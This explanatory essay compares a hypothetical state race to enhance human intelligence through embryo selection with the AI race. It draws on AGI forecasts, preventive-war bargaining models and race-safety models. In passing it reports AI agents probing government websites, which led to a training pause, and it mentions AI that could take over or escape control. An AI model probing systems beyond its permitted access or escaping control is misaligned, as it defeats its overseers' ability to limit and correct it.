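# How a national race to enhance human intelligence would differ from an AI race

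## The two races being compared

An *enhancement race* is a competition between states to raise the intelligence of their populations by biological or medical means. An *AI race* is a competition between states, and the firms based in them, to build and use the most capable AI systems first. The AI race is under way, while the enhancement race is hypothetical. Individual couples can already buy a genetic test that ranks their embryos by predicted intelligence, but a race would need governments to push the practice for the sake of national strength.

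In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mainly about superintelligent machines, the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed genetic selection as another route to greater intelligence (pp. 43–44). Once some countries have adopted it and the results start to show, he wrote, "holdouts will have strong incentives to follow suit", since a nation that abstains risks losing out in economic, scientific and military contests. That would be a race, but he also wrote that biological progress "could not be nearly as sudden and abrupt" as progress in machine intelligence, because the enhanced children have to grow up first. This delay is a reason to expect the race to differ from an AI race.

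### How the methods work

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with hormones that ripen several of a woman's eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs and a laboratory fertilises them, which typically leaves a couple with about five embryos. In *embryo selection*, a technician then takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and ranks the embryos on a genetic prediction. The doctor implants the top-ranked embryo and moves down the list if the pregnancy fails. Nobody alters any DNA, so the couple could have had any of these children by chance. The embryos differ as siblings do, because each received a different random half of each parent's genes.

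The prediction is a *polygenic score*. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny statistical association with results on intelligence tests, and researchers estimate these associations from the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. To score an embryo, a computer counts the copies of each variant that the embryo carries (none, one or two), multiplies each count by the estimated effect of that variant, and adds up the products:

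score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant and b is its estimated effect. The effects are correlations, so a variant can be used without knowing how it acts on the brain. This makes the method easy to apply but also allows errors. A variant may have a positive weight merely because families that carry it tend to be richer, which doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. A fair test of a score therefore compares siblings.

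The gain depends on how accurate the score is and how many embryos there are to choose from. The best of five random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Twenty times as many embryos give only about twice the gain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis with figures from 2016–17, points out that even a perfect score helps little when there are very few embryos. Some of the gain is also lost when the best embryo does not survive freezing or fails to implant. The analysis judged ordinary selection "more or less trivial in consequences", partly because few people would go through IVF if they did not have to.

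*Iterated embryo selection* would remove the shortage of eggs. Researchers would pick the highest-scoring embryos from a batch, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into a new batch of embryos, and select again. Each round would achieve a generation of selection without waiting for anyone to grow up. Bostrom thought ten or more rounds might fit into a few years, after which a doctor would implant an embryo. In *New Paper*, which announced a study by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, dates its first description of the method to 2009. The study, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), predicted that ordinary selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, and that the changes could be very large if eggs and sperm made from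 stem cells worked in humans.

The iterated method would be too expensive to repeat for every couple, so, as *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes, parents might have to raise children who are not genetically theirs. Many would refuse, so a government that wanted a large enhanced population would have to persuade or pay them, or find surrogate mothers.

All of this is *germline* enhancement, meaning that it sets a person's genes at the start of life and the person can pass them on. Editing an embryo's DNA is germline enhancement too, but it requires knowing which variants cause a difference, and each edit adds little while risking damage elsewhere in the genome. *Somatic* enhancement changes the cells of someone already living, and the changes are not meant to pass to that person's children. It is much quicker in principle, but Bostrom argued that it is much harder in practice, because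 the new genes have to reach a great many cells in a brain that has already developed, while an embryo has only a few cells and has yet to develop.

Germline methods carry a *maturation lag*, the 20 to 25 years between the birth of an enhanced child and that person's productive work. A somatic treatment or a drug that greatly raised adult intelligence would have no such lag, and a race to develop one would look much more like the AI race. The common view that enhancement is slow therefore depends on a technical judgement that the germline route will remain more practical, which seems sound at present but could change.

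Ordinary embryo selection is the only one of these genetic methods on sale at the end of 2026. One seller, the American startup Nucleus Genomics, screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predicts traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). It released its newest intelligence score in September 2026, claiming a gap of 14 IQ points between the top and bottom of ten embryos. A week earlier, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, had recommended that the company stop implying that it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, as Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for the country's fertility doctors, had concluded in December 2025 that polygenic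 screening of embryos is unproven and that doctors should not yet use it on patients.

Iterated selection is not yet possible in humans. The nearest step towards it came in June 2026, when a Californian startup announced that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and the stem cells into early human eggs. These eggs are immature, and so far usable eggs have been made from stem cells only in mice. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) recounts that the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi obtained healthy mouse pups from such eggs in 2016. The company's chief executive says that much work remains before it would even consider clinical trials, according to Business Standard's *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*. Besides mature eggs, iterated selection would need sperm made from stem cells and embryos that stay healthy through repeated rounds.

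### What makes a competition a race

A competition becomes a race when each side's effort leads the other to try harder, and being first or ahead brings benefits that catching up later would not. Two countries can both improve their schools for decades without racing. AI, by contrast, plausibly meets both conditions. The historian Michael Bess holds that people should not build superintelligent machines unless the machines are reliably stable and obedient, but in *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020) he also expects "strong incentives" to set that restraint aside because of the power such machines would bring.

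It is not obvious that enhancement meets either condition. Other countries would share some of the benefits of a more intelligent population, since a vaccine invented in one country can protect people in another. A race could start over the benefits that give one country an advantage over others, but how large those are is an open question.

Bostrom's two statements are in tension over the other condition, that effort on one side provokes effort on the other. He expects holdouts to follow once results start to show, but the maturation lag delays the results as well as the reward. His precedent for a quick change of mind was IVF. Before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, 18% of Americans said they would use the procedure to treat infertility, and shortly afterwards 53% said so. This is a weaker precedent for selecting for intelligence, because a healthy newborn was enough to show that IVF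 worked, whereas the first evidence that selection had worked might come from school tests after about ten years, and evidence from careers would take far longer. A government that joined sooner would be acting on a genetic forecast, or on fear that its rival's forecast was right, though that could still be enough to start a race.

Governments would also need parents' cooperation, which they do not need to build a data centre. In *SRG 4*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant doubted that modest gains would persuade many parents. Many people already decline a simple prenatal test for Down's syndrome. IVF is painful and expensive, and the benefit of a few extra IQ points is uncertain, arrives decades later and goes to the child. This argument is weaker for iterated selection, which promises a far larger gain.

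### Two kinds of stability

People who call one race "more stable" than another may mean that the rivals are less likely to keep answering each other's steps with bigger ones, or that neither side has much reason to attack. Nuclear strategists call the first arms-race stability and the second crisis stability, and the Cold War shows why they separate the two. Two powers can keep building missile submarines for years without either being tempted to strike first, because the other's submarines would survive and hit back. But two powers that have stopped building can both be tempted to strike if their few missiles sit in the open, where a first blow would destroy them.

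Even without a crisis, a state may be tempted to strike years in advance because it expects to be weaker later. This case matters most for enhancement. A race that takes a generation to produce results may give rivals plenty of time to calm down and negotiate, but it may also give the side that expects to lose twenty years' warning. An enhancement race that escalated slowly might therefore still lead to war.

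### Three supposed differences

Few authors have compared the two races directly. The argument for treating them differently depends on three claims. Bostrom makes the claim about speed, and the other two are inferences from how fertility clinics and AI systems work.

The claim about speed is that enhancement takes decades to produce benefits, while AI takes months or years. This is hard to dispute for germline methods. But the idea that slower benefits would make for a calm race is untested, and countries could decide to compete, copy or attack long before the benefits arrive.

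Enhancement is also supposed to be easier to detect than AI development. A national programme would need clinics, doctors and many families, and the resulting children would be seen at school, whereas an AI developer can improve a model without any change visible from outside the building. But selecting embryos for intelligence could be hard to distinguish from screening them for disease, because both use the same cells and DNA readings, and the difference may be one more calculation on the same data.

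The remaining claim is that an AI lead can be copied and an enhancement lead cannot. A rival can acquire the *technique*, meaning the knowledge and equipment for enhancement, but it cannot copy the *cohort*, the group of people born through it. A polygenic score is essentially a table of genetic variants and weights that fits in a file, and a rival can hire embryologists and buy laboratory equipment. But a state that obtains the whole technique on the day its rival's first enhanced children turn twenty will have no enhanced adults of its own for another twenty years, though it might persuade some of the rival's to emigrate.

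In AI there is hardly any such gap. Anyone who has a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and enough computers can run it at once, in as many copies as the computers allow. Iterated embryo selection would fall in between. Bostrom noted that the final cell lines could yield very large numbers of enhanced embryos, so a stolen flask of cells could save a rival years of laboratory work, though the rival would still have to wait two decades for the children to grow up.

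The state with the first enhanced cohort would not necessarily keep its lead. If the technique keeps improving, children born ten years later, perhaps in a rival country, could outdo that cohort. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Enhancement and obsolescence*, calls this danger an "enhanced rat race" and counts it as a reason to abandon some kinds of enhancement. Between states, the same process could leave the early leader with a cohort whose enhancements are outdated.

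The two races could also affect each other. Enhanced scientists might speed up AI research, as Bostrom expected. MIRI could not say whether that would make AI safer or more dangerous, because smarter people might be wiser about AI but might also build powerful machines before anyone had learned to control them.

There are three main views of an enhancement race. The first is that AI will make it irrelevant. Bostrom added up the delays and concluded that germline enhancement would have no significant effect before the middle of this century, and by then machines may do most of the thinking that enhanced people were meant to do. The second is that the race would matter but would be more stable than the AI race, because it would be slow enough for rivals to notice, copy and bargain. The third is that it would still be dangerous, because a state that foresees its own decline could act before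 its rival's enhanced children grow up.

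## The view that AI will arrive first and make enhancement irrelevant

This view assumes that enhancement takes decades to produce results and that AI able to do most intellectual work will arrive sooner. It also assumes that once such AI exists, a country will gain little from having somewhat more intelligent citizens, because machines will do the research and planning on which its power depends. If all of this is true, a government that began an enhancement programme today would see results only after the contest was over.

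Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who publishes as TsviBT and wants to speed up germline enhancement, wrote *FAQ* (2026) in reply to a version of this argument that he often hears. His critics mostly ask whether enhanced scientists would grow up in time to make AI safe. Their point about timing also applies to rival states, but the claim that human intelligence would stop mattering to national power needs separate support.

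### Adding up the delays

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data for effective selection, ten years for a substantial number of parents to take it up, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up. The total is 35 to 45 years, so counting from the book's publication in 2014, the benefits would begin between 2049 and 2059.

Twelve years later, researchers have collected much of the data, and companies sell scores based on it, though the value of those scores is in dispute. The ten years of uptake have hardly begun. If uptake starts at the end of 2026, adding ten years and then another 20 to 25 gives 2056 to 2061, so the early end of Bostrom's range is now seven years later.

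The children most likely to grow up before AI arrives would be the least enhanced, because the more powerful techniques would start later. A government in a hurry could pay volunteers to use ordinary embryo selection now instead of waiting for uptake. Children conceived in 2027 would reach 20 to 25 around 2048 to 2053, which is about the earliest that any germline programme could affect the workforce, but their gains would be small. Iterated embryo selection promises much more, but it needs eggs and sperm made from stem cells. If clinics could use these in 2036, which would be quick for a technique that has not yet produced a mature human egg, the first children would reach 20 to 25 around 2057 to 2062.

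Benson-Tilsen puts the lag at "at least 15 or 20 years". Using 15 years instead of 20 would move the date from 2048 to 2043. Fifteen years may be enough for a few prodigies in mathematics, but it is too short for a whole cohort, most of whom would still be at school.

### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Forecasters disagree by about two decades, partly because they are forecasting different events. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, which it defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning that he thinks it as likely as not to happen by then. A later update shortened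 the group's timelines slightly more. An automated coder could not replace all of a country's scientists, but it could speed up the development of AI that can.

Most other forecasts are about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, has a question on when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass a long Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer difficult questions across many subjects, write programs and assemble a model car. In the site's July 2026 question list, about 1,900 forecasters gave a combined date of October 2032, when children conceived in 2027 would be about four years old. For "weakly general AI", which has easier tests and needs no robotics, the date was August 2028.

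The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. It uses a more demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, is 2047.

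A median of 2050 means an even chance by that year, but only in the case where AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

That leaves roughly a 60% chance that children conceived in 2027 would reach their early twenties before AGI existed by the panel's standard. If the panel is right, the first cohort may well matter.

This is a rough figure, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists give AGI an 80%, 95% and 60% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives a 16%, 47.5% and 54% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median of those is 47.5%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is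 too high instead of too low.

The question also dates AGI's arrival late. Panelists have to agree that AGI exists, which might take years of argument, and AI that excelled only at weapons design and scientific research could change the balance between states well before it outdid the best lawyers and accountants. The institute noted in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So 40% is more likely too low than too high as an estimate of the chance that AI will overtake the first cohort.

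The short forecasts are also open to doubt. Benson-Tilsen argues against being more than about 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, which is a stronger definition than most forecasters use. He thinks present systems gained most of their abilities by absorbing what people had already worked out and written down, so rapid progress on tests is weak evidence that they can form new concepts. He also does not expect AI programmers to help much with the most important research, because a shortage of code is not holding it up. One reader replied that trial-and-error training can teach a model skills that the people who set its tasks never had, and expected the models of 2031 to be capable enough to learn to set such tasks for themselves.

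Robert Wiblin, an interviewer who covers AI, reviewed the year's evidence and found the signs of acceleration less decisive than they look. Wiblin (2026) points to the gap between AI's performance on tidy tests and its performance in messy work. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by letting AI managers run a real café and a shop. He counts the size of the gap, and how fast it is closing, among the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

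If the Metaculus forecast is right, AI will probably arrive long before any enhanced cohort grows up, but under the expert panel's forecast the cohort is slightly more likely to come first. I find the shorter forecasts more convincing than the panel's, given the institute's own warning, but they don't settle the matter.

### Whether enhanced people would still matter

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts roughly a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. It predicts this even if computing power stops growing and AI does not improve its own software. If AI arrived first and progress continued at that rate, two centuries' worth would take place while one cohort of children grew up. A few extra IQ points per person would matter little compared with a lead in AI.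 AI might also find better ways to enhance people, which would make the first cohort's enhancements outdated.

This reasoning is weaker if AI reaches human level and then improves slowly. The reader who answered Benson-Tilsen described AI that would build its own successors without human help and could eventually work out anything, but would learn slowly because it could acquire deep new skills only by building the next model. This stage might last many years, and people could still be faster at some kinds of research. A state would then want skilled scientists as well as capable AI.

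Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a late-arrival scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2045. China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, and the changes that follow probably come more slowly than they would after an early arrival. Children conceived in 2027 would by then be about to leave school. Having more capable people might decide the outcome of so close a race, but only if people still did important work that machines could not. If the machines were also better at choosing research goals and directing other machines, it would hardly matter who supervised them.

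The argument also depends heavily on enhancement being modest. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey of possible techniques, sets its target at seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. Nobody knows what thousands of such people could do, and early AGI might not outclass them in everything. But ordinary embryo selection cannot produce them. That would take something like iterated selection, so they would probably not be working before the late 2050s, and AI would have had another decade to improve by then.

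### Starting early when it is probably too late

Benson-Tilsen concedes that if AGI comes within 15 years, germline enhancement is "almost totally useless". He argues for speeding up enhancement anyway, because nobody knows that AGI will come so soon.

His illustration assumes that in every year without AGI, there is a 5% chance that it arrives in the next. This is a fairly short forecast, with a median under 14 years. The chance that AGI has still not arrived after n years is 0.95ⁿ. Now suppose that enhanced people would eventually find a way to make the world safe from AGI, and that faster work on enhancement would let them do so in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the ten years between:

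0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.05

With a yearly chance of 10%, the benefit falls to about one percentage point. He still considers that very valuable, because he expects AGI built without a solution to kill everyone.

An earlier post, *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), has a fuller model. Benson-Tilsen assumed that enhanced people would contribute nothing for the first 20 years after a method is invented, and that ten stages of research would follow, averaging two years each, for a total of about 40 years. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method in five years instead of ten lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in ten years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8. With a 3% yearly chance, having it in ten years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 3.1 points.

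The model assumes that catastrophe is otherwise certain and that the enhanced researchers will succeed if they have enough time. Benson-Tilsen says readers should scale the results down to account for both assumptions. He also treats the arrival of AGI as independent of the enhancement programme, which is doubtful, since some enhanced people might work on AI and bring it closer.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how likely the first cohort is to grow up before AGI, which is closer to what a government would want to know. From the end of 2026 to the start of 2048 is 21 years. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, the chance of no AGI by then is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. With a 10% yearly chance, it is about 11%. A government that accepted the 10% figure, and thought AGI would make the cohort worthless, should value an enhancement programme at about a ninth of what it would be worth in a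 world without AI.

Even a ninth might justify an inexpensive programme as insurance. But Benson-Tilsen's argument is weaker when a government uses it for this purpose, because one percentage point is worth much less when the goal is a somewhat more productive workforce than when the survival of humanity is at stake. The government could also spend the same money on AI, which offers an advantage sooner.

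He also hopes that a credible plan for enhancement would weaken the case for building AGI at all. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he reasons that people want AGI for things such as cures and cheap energy, and that millions of human geniuses could supply these without the danger. He guesses that the effect would not be very large. It would probably be even smaller between rival states, because a government that wants AI for its armed forces will not give it up for better medicine.

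### Methods for people already living

A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up, which would remove most of the case for calling enhancement too slow. Drugs, brain implants and somatic gene therapy have attracted attention as possible methods, but none has yet produced a large, lasting rise in the intelligence of healthy adults.

Drugs have the most evidence behind them. Trials of stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy adults have generally found small improvements in attention and memory, which is different from an ability to solve harder problems. Benson-Tilsen makes this distinction in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), which excludes treatments that only keep people awake, lift their mood or raise scores on tests that do not carry over to difficult thinking. Bostrom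 also thought drugs were unpromising. In the notes to *SRG 4*, Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, said in 2014 that it would not be surprising if creatine, a common food supplement, added three IQ points in normal people. Even if that guess were right, a rival could quickly buy creatine too.

Brain implants can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and let people with severe paralysis communicate and move robot arms. These uses all restore or replace an ability that the patient has lost. Bostrom doubted that implants would do much for healthy people, because surgery is risky and the eyes already deliver information to the brain very efficiently. The harder problem is making use of that information. Benson-Tilsen is interested in implants that would add connections within a brain or between brains, but he says it is unclear how these could raise intelligence greatly.

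Gene therapy still has difficulty reaching enough cells in an adult brain, the obstacle that Bostrom named. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the gains would be large, because some of the relevant genes may act only in childhood.

He thinks adult methods would be slow to develop because researchers would have to collect the data themselves. With genetic variants, they can learn which ones go with higher intelligence without experimenting on anyone, because billions of people already carry different combinations. No such data exists for a new implant or drug, so researchers would have to treat a volunteer, wait perhaps a year, and test for a gain that did not just come from practice at the tests. Animals are little help, since nobody knows how to measure in a mouse the kind of intelligence that matters in people. Each round of experiments could take months or years, and he expects the whole effort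 to take decades.

He makes an exception for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and says that if one existed for adult enhancement, he would probably leave his own work to join it. The grant round he was advising in 2026 planned to give away $2–4 million, but a government that feared falling behind could spend thousands of times as much and run many experiments at once. Money would not guarantee success, and no one has a clear design to spend it on. But a serious enhancement race might well shift effort towards adults, and if that led to a breakthrough, the sum of delays would no longer apply.

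### An agreed halt to AI

Enhancement would also regain its importance if governments stopped AI from advancing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, call for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a leading candidate for what should happen during the halt, with people far more intelligent than today's researchers working out how to build AI that reliably does what humanity wants. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also proposes preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence, and building other kinds of AI instead.

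Benson-Tilsen thinks a halt without such a plan would be wasted, because it would eventually fail. Governments might be able to stop the largest training runs, which need conspicuous amounts of hardware and electricity, but probably not theoretical research that a few people can do on ordinary computers. He values achieving enhancement a year sooner as much as extending the halt by a year.

If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, as the Metaculus forecasters expect, governments would have to hold it off for about 16 years for children conceived in 2027 to turn 20 first. Yudkowsky's plan needs a longer halt because the enhanced people must also do the research, which takes another 20 years on average in Benson-Tilsen's model.

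During those decades, states might compete over enhancement more seriously than they do now. Those that had agreed not to build stronger AI would still be rivals, and they would look for advantages the agreement allowed. Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen want enhanced people to help humanity as a whole, and the idea that nations would compete for them is an inference from how rivals behave. Governments able to keep such an agreement for decades might manage to limit enhancement too.

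The calls to slow AI in 2026 are for much less than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed control, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026). Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, but it intends to resume once it is confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

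Governments have gone no further. President Trump promised never to hold AI back, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026). *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two countries will talk about advanced AI, but it does not report any limit on development. A pause of weeks or months would be too short to matter for enhancement, because an enhanced child would need twenty years to grow up.

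## The view that a slow race is a stabler one

If AI does not make enhancement irrelevant, states might compete over it for decades. On the optimistic view, this slowness would make the contest safer than the AI race. An enhanced generation would strengthen a country a little each year, so its rivals would never face a sudden loss. They would also have time to negotiate, start programmes of their own and correct mistakes.

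None of the writers discussed so far defends this view as a whole. Bostrom observed that biological progress would be gradual, but he did not argue that a gradual race would be peaceful. The rest of the case has to come from theories of war and models of AI races. Those theories and models are not about enhancement, so applying their results to it is an inference.

### Why states fight over future power

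War destroys lives and wealth, so two states would both gain by agreeing, without fighting, on roughly the outcome a war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that it will later have the power and incentive to break.

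Suppose one state is becoming stronger, and its rival still has a good chance of winning if it attacks now. To avoid this, the rising state offers to demand no more in future than it does today. But both sides know that once it is stronger, it will be able to get more by threatening war, and no court can hold it to its word. The declining state may then prefer a *preventive war*, a war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if it does not expect an attack or think its rival unusually aggressive. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

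The speed of the change matters because there is a limit to how much the rising state can concede in advance. It can give up territory or influence this year to make up for what it will take later. When the other state expects a small loss, this year's concessions can cover it, and the two can bargain again next year. A large, sudden loss may exceed anything the rising state could concede beforehand.

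Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the *bargaining surplus*, which is what is left to divide after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. Powell applied this to disputes over land that is a source of military strength. If each strip of land changes the balance only slightly, the states can keep trading strips without a war. But handing over a mountain pass may change the balance so abruptly that the owner would rather fight.

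### A worked example

In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as influence over a region. The rising state makes a demand each year, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole benefit from then on. Fearon's condition for preventive war is equivalent to

δΔ/(1 − δ) > p + c(1 − δ)

Here p is the rising state's present chance of winning a war, which largely determines the share it can demand in peace. Δ is how much that chance will rise next year. c is the cost of war to the declining state, measured in years of the whole benefit. δ is the discount factor, the value of a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now.

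The left side is the present value of losing a share Δ every year from next year on. The right side is the most that the rising state could hand over this year. This is the share p that the rising state's strength would earn it, plus a little more that it can normally extract because its rival wants to avoid a war. The declining state fights when the loss is larger than the most it could receive in compensation.

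For illustration, let δ be 0.95, p be 0.3 and c be 5. The right side is then 0.3 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.55, and the left side is 19 times Δ. The dividing line is a yearly shift of 0.55/19, or about 0.029. Now suppose that the rising state's chance of winning a war will go from 0.3 to 0.5. Whether this leads to war depends on how long it takes:

| Time taken | Shift per year | Value of the loss | Most the rising state can give up | Result |
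|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.55 | War |
| 5 years | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.55 | War |
| 10 years | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.55 | Peace |
| 30 years | 0.0067 | 0.13 | 0.55 | Peace |

When the change takes 30 years, the rising state takes about 42% of the benefit in the first year instead of 55%, and its rival accepts. The two states face the same choice every year. As the rising state's chance of winning grows, it has more to offer, so the danger is greatest at the start.

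This is the best theoretical support for the optimistic view, because both countries end up equally strong in every row and only the faster changes lead to war. But the result depends on how patient the states are. If δ is above about 0.983 instead of 0.95, even the 30-year shift leads to war in the model.

This is partly because the model fixes the cost of war at five years of the benefit, while a more patient state has more future years to weigh against that cost. Powell noticed this effect in a related model of Fearon's and tried assuming instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of all future benefits. However, Krainin (2015) showed that even relatively slow shifts in power can cause a preventive war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. A very patient state cares almost as much about the thirtieth year as about the first, so many small losses can add up to a large one.

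This is a problem for the optimistic view, because only patient governments would have much reason to start a programme that pays off in 25 years. A benefit 25 years away is worth about 28% of the same benefit today if δ is 0.95, and about 65% if δ is 0.983. The governments most likely to enter an enhancement race are therefore the ones least reassured by a slow shift.

### Whether the shift would really be gradual

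The slow turnover of workers is some reason to expect a gradual change. If people work for about 40 years, roughly one worker in forty is new each year. Even if a country enhanced every baby born after a certain date, its workforce would not be entirely enhanced until 40 years after the first of them started work. A real programme would begin with far fewer children. AI developers don't face this limit because they can copy a finished model at once.

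But averages could be misleading. If military power depended on a handful of exceptional scientists, a small first cohort might make one discovery that changed the balance of power within a few years. A treatment that worked on adults would also remove the limit that births impose. The worked example favours enhancement only if its effects grow about as fast as the enhanced share of the population.

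Slow change also reduces the pressure to act first in a crisis. Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its rival. Enhancing intelligence creates little first-strike advantage. An enhanced ten-year-old will be no more useful to the army in a month, so a government loses almost nothing by negotiating for that long.

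In an AI race, a month could matter a great deal if one side believed its rival was close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in that period, mainly because of the commitment problem.

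A war over enhancement might also fail to settle the dispute. Fearon's model assumes that the winner settles it for good, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. Bombs could destroy a country's clinics, but its scientists would still know how to select embryos and could start again. To end the programme permanently, an attacker might have to occupy the country or install a government it trusted. That would cost far more than a raid on a few buildings, and a higher cost of war makes peace easier to keep. If c in the worked example is 10 years instead of 5, the dividing line rises from 0.029 to about 0.042 a year.

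### Safety in a short race and a long one

A race can also do harm without causing a war, if competitors neglect safety to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. It assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, which gives each team a reason to finish first even if it has to skimp on precautions. In the model, adding teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about each other.

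A simplified race between two teams shows how this can happen. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and 1, and can give up an amount of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its skill plus the safety it gives up. The faster team wins, and the chance of disaster equals the amount of safety that the winner gave up. Each team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each does best by giving up half its safety. Giving up more would help it win more often but turn too many of its wins into disasters. The chance of disaster is therefore 50%.

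If both teams know both levels of skill, the weaker team will lose unless it takes risks, so it has nothing to lose by abandoning safety altogether. To be sure of staying ahead, the stronger team has to give up an amount of safety equal to 1 minus the gap in skill. The gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. If skill can vary from 0 to 2, and therefore matters more, the chance of disaster is zero when the teams lack this information and about 42% when they have it.

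This is a problem for anyone who hopes openness would calm an enhancement race. Two governments that watched each other for decades would learn a lot about who was ahead, and the one slightly behind might cut corners to catch up. However, the model assumes a single prize for finishing first, and enhancement has no obvious finishing line. A later cohort can outdo an earlier one, so a country that is behind has less reason to gamble everything on speed. Governments could also share a different kind of information, such as which genetic variants turned out to cause illness, which would help both avoid accidents.

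Who suffers from an accident also matters. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race for AI supremacy in which teams can behave safely or unsafely. They distinguish when safety is best for everyone from when competing teams come to adopt it. They also compare disasters that harm only the reckless team with disasters that harm everyone. A failed enhancement programme would mostly harm the country that ran it. If a government rushed an unsafe technique into use, its own citizens would become ill and its own cohort would be weaker. A powerful AI that escaped control could also harm those who had been careful.

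Han and colleagues also consider the risk of being found out, including cases where the repercussions last longer. This risk grows with the length of the race. If a team that cuts corners has a 5% chance of exposure each year, its total chance is about 10% in a two-year race and 64% in a twenty-year race. In a short race, a reckless team may win before anyone can punish it. Exposure would harm an enhancement programme that relied on volunteers, because parents could stop taking part. It would be less of a threat to a government that could compel or deceive them.

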